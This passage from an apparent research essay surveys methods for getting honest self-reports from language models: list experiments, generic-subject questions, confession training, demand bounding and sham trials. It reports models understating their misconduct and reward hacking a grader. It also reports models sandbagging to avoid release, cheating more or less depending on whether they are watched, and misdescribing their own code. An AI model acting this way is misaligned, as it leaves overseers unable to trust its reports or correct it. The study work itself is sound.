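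Adding the claim about surveillance raised the count for all three models. Sonnet and Gemini also showed some agreement with the other three claims, while GPT-5 showed almost none. When Chupilkin asked direct yes-or-no questions, Sonnet rejected all four claims, and Gemini and GPT-5 accepted only the one about surveillance. For GPT-5, the list therefore revealed no agreement that the direct questions had missed.

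As a control, Chupilkin added "The Sun rises in the West" to the list. This had no effect on the count, so the model was not simply giving higher numbers for longer lists. But that statement is obviously false, whereas "can sometimes be justified" is a weak claim that a model could reasonably count either way. A better control would be a debatable but harmless claim, such as "A hot dog is a sandwich". If its apparent support also rose when it was part of a list, the rise would come from the format rather than from anything the model was concealing.

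Chupilkin's result is compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's null result, because a list can raise the overall level of agreement without showing where a behaviour is most common. Chupilkin did not compare the models' answers with their behaviour.

### Comparing two situations

A paired comparison asks the model in which of two situations it is more likely to show a behaviour, instead of asking for a rate. Blandfort and Pawar swapped the order of the two situations in half the runs, since a model may favour whichever option comes first. They ranked situations by how often the model chose them.

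This was the most successful of the methods that gave the model only a description, with a correlation of +0.22. On PropensityBench, where direct questions had produced only denials, the correlation was +0.21.

Much of the gain from the paired comparison may come from the task being easier rather than less embarrassing, a possibility Blandfort and Pawar also mention. Choosing the likelier of two situations doesn't require putting a number on either. The comparison also helped at least as much on MMLU accuracy, where the correlation rose from +0.06 to +0.29, even though there is little embarrassment in saying which of two subjects one knows better.

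The method ranks types of question but doesn't give rates, so a model that gives way in 2% of history questions and 4% of law questions looks the same as one that does so in 20% and 90%. The average behaviour of other models also remained a much better predictor. Still, an evaluator deciding where to test first would do better to ask for comparisons than for percentages.

### Asking about AI assistants in general

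A generic-subject question replaces "what would you do?" with a question about what capable AI assistants in general would do. Blandfort and Pawar asked what 100 capable AI agents would do if each faced exactly the same situation. The table shows how far the average prediction was from the measured rate, in percentage points.

| Behaviour | Asked about "you" | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
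| Giving way to a user's objection | −8 | +5 |
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 |
| Breaking airline policy | −12 | −5 |
| Using a forbidden tool (PropensityBench) | −42 | −35 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
| Severe misconduct such as blackmail | −33 | −17 |
| Answering MMLU questions correctly | −8 | −15 |

Across the six harmful behaviours, asking about "you" lowered the predicted rate by 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 11 to 19. When the models saw the exact test items, the difference was 9 points. Asking about "you" also raised the predicted accuracy on MMLU, where a high number looks good, so it doesn't simply lower every estimate. Blandfort and Pawar call this a self-serving shift. They added the analysis after seeing the test results, so it deserves less confidence than the predictions they had fixed in advance.

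Removing the shift did not bring the answers closer to the truth overall. The average absolute error was 27 points for the generic question and 25 for the direct one. On reward hacking, the direct question produced a small average understatement, while the generic question produced a large overstatement. The generic question did order the conditions somewhat better (+0.16 against +0.04). With the exact items, the difference between the two questions (+0.28 against +0.24) could easily be chance.

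The generic question differed not only in its subject but also in asking about a population of 100 agents, which might lead a model to give a graded estimate when it would otherwise answer "never". Blandfort and Pawar therefore tested the phrasing on the six smaller models. They varied whether the final question was about "you" or a typical capable assistant, and separately whether the preceding description used "you" or "an AI assistant". The table shows the correlation with behaviour, with the share of answers that were exactly zero in brackets.

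| | Question about "you" | Question about a typical assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Description says "you" | +0.11 (72%) | +0.19 (49%) |
| Description says "an AI assistant" | +0.07 (75%) | +0.06 (54%) |

In the top row, changing only the subject of the question produced almost exactly the same advantage as the original generic question, so the population of 100 agents did not cause the advantage. In the bottom row, where the description never uses "you", the advantage in correlation disappeared, but the difference in zeros remained.

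These numbers probably explain why third-person framing failed while the generic question reduced the understatement. Rewriting the description in the third person left the share of zeros almost unchanged when the final question was still about the model itself. Making that question generic lowered the share by more than 20 percentage points. In the replies that changed most, a question about "you" produced a statement of policy ("I would not"), while the generic question produced an estimate of how often assistants behave that way. A third-person description of the same model can still prompt a statement of policy.

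Models can also give the policy answer when asked about other models. Blandfort and Pawar asked each of the six models about each of the others by name. On PropensityBench, every model gave the same denial for every named model, but gave graded answers about AI agents in general. Part of what looks like self-flattery may therefore be a reluctance to attribute a fault to any particular model. Comparing "you" with "AI agents in general" can't separate the two. To isolate self-flattery, an evaluator should also ask the same question about a named competitor. Not all models respond this way, since Claude Sonnet 4, which was not among the six, gave graded answers about them by name on PropensityBench.

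### Why a less biased answer is still not about the model

Suppose model A gives way in 10 of 100 conversations and model B in 50. Each reports 15 when asked about itself and 30 when asked about AI assistants in general. The generic answers are unbiased on average, because the true average of the two models is 30. But both models still give the same number, so the evaluator can't tell which one gives way more often. Adding 15 points to each self-report would have the same result.

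If a model knew something about its own tendencies, that knowledge should appear in the difference between its answer about assistants in general and its answer about "you". A model that shows a behaviour more than others do should lower its number less than they do when the question changes to "you", and might even raise it. Blandfort and Pawar tested this across conditions by comparing this difference with how far the model's measured behaviour departed from the average of other models. In four versions of the test, the correlation lay between −0.03 and +0.05, and every interval included zero.

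Models also share the bias. In the PropensityBench data that Blandfort and Pawar used for tuning, a model's self-reports were too low by 32 points on average, and other models' self-reports were too low by the same amount when used to predict that model's behaviour. The generic question removes this bias, but the opinion that remains is also largely shared. That opinion can be useful when no one can measure the behaviour, and Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking the generic question with the exact test items in such cases. The evaluator should then report the answer as a forecast about AI assistants in general, because it doesn't distinguish her model from the others.

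### The bogus pipeline

While the methods so far try to make the truth easier to tell, a bogus pipeline makes lying seem riskier. Researchers convince participants that a machine can detect their true attitudes or behaviour, then ask them to fill in an ordinary questionnaire. Jones and Sigall proposed it in 1971 on the premise that people don't want a machine to contradict them. Someone who believes the machine works thinks they must either admit something embarrassing or be exposed for both doing it and lying about it.

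In studies of smoking, the check is a breath or saliva sample. Aguinis, Pierce and Quigley (1993), in *Conditions Under Which a Bogus Pipeline Procedure Enhances the Validity*, describe a 1977 study by Evans and colleagues in which adolescents reported more smoking when they expected this check. Some later studies found no difference. Combining 30 comparisons from 15 documents, Aguinis and colleagues found that the procedure increased the share of people who said they smoked frequently. The size of the increase depended on how the researchers presented the machine, what kind of questionnaire they compared it with, and whether most participants actually smoked.

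*Twenty years of bogus pipeline research* (Roese and Jamieson, 1993) reviewed 31 social psychology studies and also found a reliable effect, consistent with less socially desirable answering. The effect was larger when participants had to guess what the machine would show.

Nobody appears to have published a test of a bogus pipeline on a language model. An evaluator could easily write the prompt, for instance by falsely claiming that a probe reads the model's honest answer from its internal activity. Anthropic describes an experiment in which researchers trained open-weight models to answer "did you lie?" The resulting detectors scored 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. A model trained on text about such work has good reason to doubt an infallible detector, and the false claim would damage trust as much as a false cover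 story would.

The evaluator can avoid the lie because she does intend to check. She can truthfully tell the model that she will measure how often it gives way in 100 conversations and compare the result with its answer. This keeps the part of the bogus pipeline that should matter, the expectation that a false answer will be discovered. If the model's answers still don't improve, ignorance becomes a more likely explanation than concealment. Concealment remains possible, because a model trained to give the same denial in every setting would not change its answer when told it will be checked.

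### Training models to confess

A developer can reward candour directly in training instead of looking for a prompt that makes it easier. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (3 December 2025) describes how the company did this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers a user, a system message asks it for a second output, called a confession. The confession lists the instructions and constraints that the answer should have satisfied, assesses whether the answer satisfied each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

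A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a task can therefore keep its reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line where informants can turn themselves in and keep the proceeds.

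The reward model can make mistakes, so training might teach the model to write false confessions that fool the reward model. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will usually be the easier way to earn the reward. Suppose a coding problem is so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it but a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Cheating then earns more than trying to solve it. A false denial in the confession might also have a 50% chance of success, but the model can easily point to the line of code where it cheated, and the grader can easily check it. Honesty earns more as long as an honest confession convinces the grader more than half the time.

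OpenAI tested this with a grader that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences that alternated between exactly 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the grader became worse at spotting failures as training went on. The same grader scored the model's confessions, but they still became more accurate, and the model eventually confessed to nearly all its failures.

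The argument works best for faults that are easy to demonstrate. If a model reports that nothing went wrong, the grader has to check the whole answer to verify this, which is as hard as grading the task itself. A model that could predict which faults the grader would miss could deny those and confess to the rest. The counting experiment doesn't test this case, because the model could show the grader each miscounted sentence.

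In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That percentage is of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so if it had misbehaved in 20% of them, it would have failed to confess about a fifth of its misconduct. OpenAI reports that most missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised its mistake. If so, the training mainly overcomes reluctance to report, and the model still fails to report misconduct it doesn't recognise.

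A follow-up by Barak and colleagues, using a somewhat improved version of the training, compared confessions before and after. When the model had behaved well, it seldom made false confessions, either before or after training. When it had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to say that the misbehaviour had caused it to fail an objective. Such confessions became less common in one test, which told the model that a score above 50% would prevent its release. Some models deliberately answer badly when told this. After training, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the threshold. An evaluator who asks "Did you change your answer because the user objected?" is also asking about a reason, so she should expect less from a confession than if she asked only whether the answer changed.

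A confession also describes one finished answer that is still in the model's context. It doesn't estimate what the model would do in 100 future conversations, and neither OpenAI publication tests whether the training improves such estimates. The publications also don't show that the model has special access to what it did. Barak and colleagues note that it can draw on its own internal activity from the original task, but leave open whether its confessions are more accurate for its own transcripts than for another model's. If they were no more accurate, a separate model could read the transcript and write the report.

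OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept that used relatively little computation. A confession covers the faults specified in its format, so it may miss misbehaviour that nobody anticipated. Written reasoning might reveal such misbehaviour, but confessions worked even when the model had written no reasoning.

### Other training methods and false confessions

Models sometimes admit misconduct without special training. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), the source of Blandfort and Pawar's test of lying under pressure, sent models a follow-up message meant to remove the pressure and asked whether they had just lied. The models' answers matched the benchmark's own labels in 83.6% of clear cases. This result, too, concerns what a model has just done, with the evidence still in the conversation.

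Training on simple admissions can carry over to harder ones. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to admit factual errors in their earlier answers. The models then became more likely to reveal hidden objectives the researchers had given them, even when pressured in the prompt to conceal them.

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, found a similar but incomplete effect in five settings where Claude models gave dishonest answers. Training on honest replies to prompts that encouraged deception raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt asking for honesty raised it to 65%. The methods helped least with a model that had a hidden goal, the setting closest to a question about tendencies. The researchers could not be sure how well that model knew its own goal, so some of its remaining failures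 may not have been dishonest.

Later methods keep the honest reporter partly separate from the ordinary model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts it in an adapter, a small set of added weights that is inactive while the model does its normal work. Training the reporter therefore can't change the behaviour it reports on, as it did when Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach models their own rates. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* also uses an adapter. Its method detected all seven behaviours that researchers had hidden in models, but still produced some false descriptions, about half as many as an earlier adapter method.

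A method that makes admissions easier may also lead a model to admit to things it doesn't do. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B admitted to four traits it hadn't been trained to have on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Some of Llama's admissions may have been correct, since one of the traits was inventing citations, which language models do without special training.

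*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gives a clearer example. Researchers trained student models on the output of models with hidden quirks, then questioned the students about their goals. A control student trained on a harmless model's output also made specific, sinister confessions about maximising engagement and collecting data, though nobody had given it such goals. The details came largely from the question. This demand effect is the opposite of denial, because the model gives the guilty answer that the question seems to invite. An evaluator who uses a confession method should put the same questions to a model known to lack the behaviour, and give little weight to an admission that both models make.

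## Measuring how much demand remains

No control removes every cue, so an evaluator also needs to know how much the remaining cues could have changed an answer. She can estimate this by finding out what answers the cues produce on their own, or by adding a stronger cue and measuring how much the answer changes.

### Readers and pretenders

Orne recruited people who never underwent the treatment and checked whether they produced the same results as people who did. He called them quasi-controls. They show what people can produce from the cues alone, whereas an ordinary control group shows what happens without the treatment.

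Some quasi-controls only read about the procedure, as in Orne's pre-experimental inquiry. Corneille and Lush cite a 1967 study by Bem, who gave observers the instructions and materials from experiments on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that is supposed to make people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have done. The observers had done nothing to cause this discomfort, but they still predicted the real participants' answers. Other quasi-controls pretend to be affected by the treatment. Hypnosis researchers asked some people to behave as if they were hypnotised, and experimenters could not tell them from people who really were hypnotised.

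Such a match means that the hypnotised people's behaviour is no evidence of hypnosis, since people can produce it without being hypnotised. It doesn't prove that the hypnotised people were faking too.

For an ordinary question about a model's tendencies, a quasi-control who only reads the question adds little, because the model under study only reads the question too. Quasi-controls become more useful when the evaluator has changed the model. Suppose she trains it to give way to users more often, tells it that she has changed how it responds to objections, and asks it to estimate again how often it gives way. Its estimate rises from 12 in 100 to 40 in 100. Either the model has some information about its new behaviour, or it has inferred from her description that the estimate should go up.

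She creates a reader by giving an untrained copy the same description, presented as a document, and asking it what number the trained model reported. She creates a simulator by telling an untrained copy to answer as though it had received the training. If both produce numbers near 40, the description was enough to produce the trained model's answer.

Language models are good at playing roles, so the simulators' reports are likely to match the trained model's in overall number or tone. The researcher should therefore also check something the description doesn't reveal, such as whether the training made the model give way much more in law than in history. If the trained model's reports rank the subjects correctly and the simulators' reports don't, the trained model has reported something it could not get from the cues.

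### Pushing the answer both ways

Quasi-controls can show that cues are sufficient to produce an answer, but not how much the cues changed it. To measure that, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, propose telling one group that the researchers expect high answers and another that they expect low ones. If these announcements affect answers more than any cue already in the study, the answer people would give without demand lies between the two groups' results.

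Suppose the evaluator asks the model, in separate conversations, how many times in 100 it would abandon a correct answer. One version of the question describes the user as a beginner and the other as an expert. She asks each version with no stated expectation, after saying she expects a low number, and after saying she expects a high one.

| | Low number expected | Nothing stated | High number expected |
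|---|---|---|---|
| First wording (beginner) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Second wording (expert) | 15% | 25% | 45% |

For the first wording, the neutral report is between 4% and 30%. The cues already in the question may therefore have raised the answer by up to 8 points or lowered it by up to 18.

Without a stated expectation, the model reports 13 points more for experts. To find the limits on that difference, write L and H for the answers when she states a low or a high expectation, with 1 and 2 for the two wordings. The difference without demand lies between

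L₂ − H₁ = 15 − 30 = −15 and H₂ − L₁ = 45 − 4 = +41.

She therefore can't rule out that the model would report deferring less to experts if the questions didn't favour any answer. Each of the four limits is an estimate, so random variation widens the range further.

The range is wide because it allows for the worst case, in which the cues push the two answers as far as possible in opposite directions. de Quidt and colleagues also compare groups that received the same announcement. Here the difference is 15 − 4 = 11 points when the evaluator expects low numbers and 45 − 30 = 15 points when she expects high ones, both close to the original 13. In their experiment on whether pay makes people work harder, these estimates all fell within 10% of the ordinary estimate.

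This narrower comparison needs stronger assumptions. After the announcement, the model must hold the same belief about what she wants under both wordings, and that belief must shift both answers by the same amount. If the word "expert" makes the model more sensitive to her expectations, the two shifts don't cancel.

The limits can also help separate missing self-knowledge from adjustment. If the model gives way in 50% of tests with beginners, even the highest neutral report, 30%, is 20 points too low, so missing self-knowledge must account for at least 20 points of the error. If the model gives way in 20% of those tests, adjustment alone could explain why it reported 12%.

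Hsu and Arnesen came close to trying this on models when they named a correct or an incorrect objective in their safety test, but they were measuring conduct and did not use the results as limits.

### When the limits fail

Bounding assumes that a stated cue either moves answers in the direction it suggests or leaves them unchanged. It also assumes that the stated cue is at least as strong as whatever in the study already suggests an answer.

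de Quidt and colleagues use a simple model of belief to show why strength matters. Let b be the participant's belief about what the researcher wants, from −1 (certainly a low answer) to +1 (certainly a high one). Let n and s be the strengths of the natural and stated cues, where strength is the probability that the participant gives to the cue being a real sign of the researcher's wishes and not noise. If the natural cue points low and the stated cue points high, then

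b = (s − n) / (1 − sn).

With n = 0.6 and s = 0.8, b is about +0.38, so the participant now leans towards a high answer and the result can serve as an upper limit. With s = 0.4, b is about −0.26. The announcement has weakened the participant's belief that the researcher wants a low answer but has not reversed it, so the participant still answers below the neutral report and the result is too low to serve as an upper limit.

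In most human experiments, an explicit statement of what the experimenter expects is probably stronger than anything people could infer from the design. This is less certain when a model answers questions about its faults. Blandfort and Pawar found that every model denied it would ever use the forbidden tool in PropensityBench, and one sentence saying that the evaluator expects high numbers might not change that answer. She would then get lower and upper limits of 0%, which look perfectly precise, but her cue may simply have been too weak.

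She could strengthen the cue, but a strong enough cue becomes an instruction. If she says that only numbers above 80 are useful, the model may answer 90, and an upper limit of 90% is almost uninformative. The best cue is the weakest one that still outweighs the natural cue, but she can't measure the natural cue's strength directly.

A model that suspects a trap can violate both assumptions. This is a serious danger in the running example because evaluators also state expectations to test for sycophancy. If the evaluator says she expects a high number, the model may infer that she is testing whether it will agree with her, and answer lower to show independence. Suppose the answer falls from 12% to 8% when she says she expects a high number, and to 4% when she says she expects a low one. The original answer is outside the limits of 4% and 8%, so she can see that something has gone wrong.

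If the model suspects a trap in both cases and responds by repeating 12%, she is less likely to notice. The limits then meet at 12%, as they would if the model didn't tend to follow her expectations, even though other cues may still be affecting the answer. De Quidt and colleagues recognise a version of this problem in people. Participants who are used to second-guessing what experimenters want may treat the announcement as uninformative, and the method then no longer works, which is another practical reason not to deceive models.

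The announcement can be true. In the original wording, the researchers said they expected participants "who are shown these instructions" to do more, or less, than they normally would. Because those instructions included the announcement, the researchers could honestly expect that effect. An evaluator can use the same wording unless she has reason to think her model will do the opposite.

Few people did the opposite of what the researchers asked. In one version of the experiment, the same participants made a choice with and without the announcement. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth report in *Online Appendix* that when the researchers asked for a higher action, 180 of 266 people sharing money with a stranger moved as asked and 7 moved the other way. For a risky investment, 146 of 247 moved as asked and 16 moved the other way. The method can tolerate a few such defiers as long as the people who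 comply outweigh them.

Models don't reliably follow a stated direction either. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) told 22 models not to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. The overall tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest prompt, but in four models a prompt against cheating increased it. The instruction was about conduct, so this is only indirect evidence about self-reports, but it shows that an average over models can hide some that change in the opposite direction.

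By branching the conversation, an evaluator can check which way the announcements move her own model's answers. She adds a different announcement to each branch just before the question and repeats this with many wordings. If some wordings move the answers the wrong way, she should report those results separately, because averaging them with the others would make the limits too narrow.

### How large are demand effects in people?

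Human studies suggest that announcing an expectation usually has a small effect. De Quidt and colleagues ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants, using 11 standard economic tasks. When they told one group that they expected more of an action and another that they expected less, the groups differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. The gap ranged from almost zero for unpaid effort to 0.29 for people deciding how much money to return to someone who had trusted them with it. When the researchers instead said that participants would be doing them a favour by doing more or less of the action, the average gap rose to 0.6 standard deviations, ranging from 0.23 to 1.06.

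*Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018), the study with more than 12,000 participants that Tabach cited, found no demand effect on average. The researchers repeated five political science experiments. In one, participants read a news article about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some read a version that stressed the group's right to free speech. Before each experiment, the researchers gave randomly chosen participants anything from a hint about its focus to a full statement of the hypothesis. This did not change the difference between treatment and control groups. The researchers also offered some participants money for answering as expected. This produced a demand effect in some cases, but they detected none when they pooled all the experiments.

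In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) studied 2,254 people in experiments on sharing money, judging a moral dilemma, and changing attitudes to a group. Telling people the hypothesis changed what they believed the study was about, but not how they behaved or what they said. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review of this literature by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), concludes that the potential impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

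Coles and colleagues combined 252 effects from 52 studies in *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*. They found an average shift towards the stated hypothesis of 0.21 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.31. But the effects varied widely, and a new one would probably fall between −0.46 and +0.89. If the effects follow a bell curve with the reported spread, about a quarter go against the hypothesis. A researcher who knows only the average therefore can't tell whether demand has inflated her own result, hidden it or had no effect.

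These findings disagree less than they seem to. With an average of 0.21 and that much variation, many studies could still find no effect. The studies also measured different things. The 0.13 is the gap between two groups that researchers pushed in opposite directions, while Mummolo and Peterson tested whether knowing the hypothesis changed the difference between treatment and control. A cue that raises answers equally in treatment and control doesn't change that difference.

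The strength of the cue also matters, since asking for a favour had more than four times the effect of stating an expectation. In *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), Sood objects that participants may fail to show demand effects only because they aren't paying attention. That may explain some of the null results, but it doesn't fit Woodley and colleagues' experiments well, because their participants took in the hypothesis and still didn't act on it.

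### Why this is little comfort with models

Rosnow and Rosenthal's three conditions (receiving the cue, being motivated to act on it and being able to) help explain why the human results may not carry over to language models. Online participants may skim the cue or not care about the researcher's hypothesis. Mummolo and Peterson suggest that people also have limited ability to confirm a hypothesis even when they want to. In a between-subjects experiment, they have to work out what the researcher expects from their group without seeing what the other groups were shown.

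A model processes the whole prompt, and developers train it to respond to what users appear to want. It can also write a different number without giving anything up. People in the economic tasks often had to give up money or work harder to please the researchers, and de Quidt and colleagues estimated that participants in the effort task valued pleasing them about as much as a 20% rise in their pay rate. So models probably satisfy all three conditions more easily than people filling in an online survey, although the comparison is not exact.

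Models have also shown much larger shifts than 0.13 standard deviations. In Salecha and colleagues' study, GPT-4's personality scores moved by 1.20 human standard deviations as it saw more of the questionnaire. Cao and colleagues changed the scores a model gave company reports just by saying what the scores were for. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes a study by Ray, Srivastava and colleagues in which ten models faced everyday dilemmas with a rule that required them to set aside a value such as sympathy. The models followed the rule more often when the prompt indicated that someone might monitor their answers than when it indicated that nobody would. Averaged over 32 values, the gap ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model.

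The size of the gap also depended on which value was involved. After allowing for measurement noise, the researchers attributed about a quarter of the variation to the pairing of model and value. However, they worded the rule differently for each value, so they could not fully separate the effect of the value from that of the wording. An evaluator who measures demand on one topic therefore shouldn't assume that her model is equally sensitive on others.

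The effect can also differ greatly between two versions of the same model. In peralice's November 2026 test, the added line about a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. An evaluator who relied on the Fable 5.1 result would have greatly underestimated the effect on Fable 5.2.

This is the kind of comparison that cheema asked Anthropic to publish. But it covers only one environment, which was built to offer an obvious opportunity to cheat. peralice also chose this line because it had seemed the most telling of several changes in earlier work. The 34% may still be lower than the rate in real work, since a model can suspect a test even without the extra line. Fable 5.2 did cheat on a separate programming task whose flaws nobody had planted as bait.

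The test also measured conduct, not self-report. An evaluator could also ask the model how often it would take the shortcut, with and without the same line. If the reported rate fell from 34% to 7% along with the conduct, the reports would be accurate in both settings, and correcting them for demand would make them less accurate. If the model reported 7% in both, its answer would be accurate only for announced tests. The evaluator can't tell from the change in the reports alone whether they are accurate.

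The study includes one warning about a model's accounts of its own work. When peralice first skimmed the runs that a grader had marked as cheating, the model's descriptions of its solutions made the grader look mistaken. A closer look showed that the numbers in the descriptions differed from those in the model's code, and that the grader had been right.

### Trials in which nothing happened

Asking whether a treatment changed anything suggests that it should have. A researcher can measure how often that suggestion alone produces a report of change by running sham trials, which follow the usual procedure but leave out the treatment. Any change the participant reports in a sham trial is a false alarm.

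Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, included sham trials in a test of whether models can report an induced state. Earlier researchers had found a direction in the internal activity of several open-weight models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. Ferrara added this direction while a model worked on a neutral task, then asked whether anything had changed. The model could choose pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotional content, or nothing. In sham trials, Ferrara asked the same question without adding any direction.

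Unmodified versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B gave false alarms in fewer than 1% of sham trials. This held for all three wordings of the question, including one that mentioned a possible intervention, so the question alone did not lead these models to report a change that had not happened.

The result was very different for a version of Qwen2.5 7B that the earlier researchers had trained to stop denying feelings. With one wording, it reported "a pattern with no emotional character" in 90% to 96% of trials, while the ordinary model never did. It gave this answer just as often in sham trials as in steered ones, so the training had replaced one standard answer with another. Without the sham trials, an evaluator might have concluded that the model could now notice the intervention and talk about it.

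A low false-alarm rate is not enough to show that reports are accurate, because a model that always answers "nothing" passes every sham trial. A more useful measure is how much more often the model reports a change in real trials than in sham trials. Qwen2.5 32B, without the extra training, answered "nothing" in all 17,640 of its reports, including those about trials in which Ferrara had steered it, so both rates were zero.

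Ferrara also had to show that the question could detect an induced state. A probe that read the models' activity just before they reported could tell pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. After further training on 80 tasks, four of the model versions could name the induced state almost perfectly on 40 new tasks, even though the visible text was the same in every condition. The information was therefore present and could be reported in this format, but the models did not report it without that training. Training Qwen to stop denying feelings did not make it name pain correctly either, so reluctance to admit feelings is probably not the main reason for the failure.

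Sham trials need to be combined with other controls, because steering changes more than the state the evaluator asks about. In a further test, Ferrara kept the pain direction active while Llama answered the question. At the highest strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of its reports about itself, compared with a false-alarm rate below 1%. But when Ferrara asked the equally steered model to judge the tone of a neutral passage by someone else, it named pain in 38.3% of cases. Steering had affected the model's answers in general, so the word "pain" in its self-reports was not evidence that it had noticed anything about itself.

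Steering sometimes made a model's answers to ordinary tasks self-critical, so a model that reread them could infer that something was wrong without any access to its internal state. Ferrara therefore also showed each model its altered answer with the steering removed. With the wording that came closest to producing a correct report, Llama named pain in 4 of 120 trials when Ferrara reapplied the steering to the earlier text, and in 3 of the same 120 when it had only the text.

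An evaluator can run sham trials for questions about sycophancy without steering the model. Suppose she wants to know whether a model can report that it changed an answer only because the user disagreed. In the real trials, the user disputes a correct answer and the model changes it. In the sham trials, the user corrects a misprint in the question, which makes a different answer correct, and the model changes its answer for that reason. In both, she then asks, "Did you change your answer only because the user disagreed?"

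Suppose the model answers yes in 40% of the real trials and 35% of the sham trials. Most of its admissions of sycophancy in the real trials then probably come from the accusing question, and only the difference of 5 percentage points is possible evidence of self-knowledge. Even that difference could come from reading the conversation, since the model can see the misprint. To test this, she can give both kinds of transcript to another model and ask why the answer changed. If that model tells the two kinds apart equally well, the 5 points are no evidence that the original model has information about itself that an outside reader lacks.
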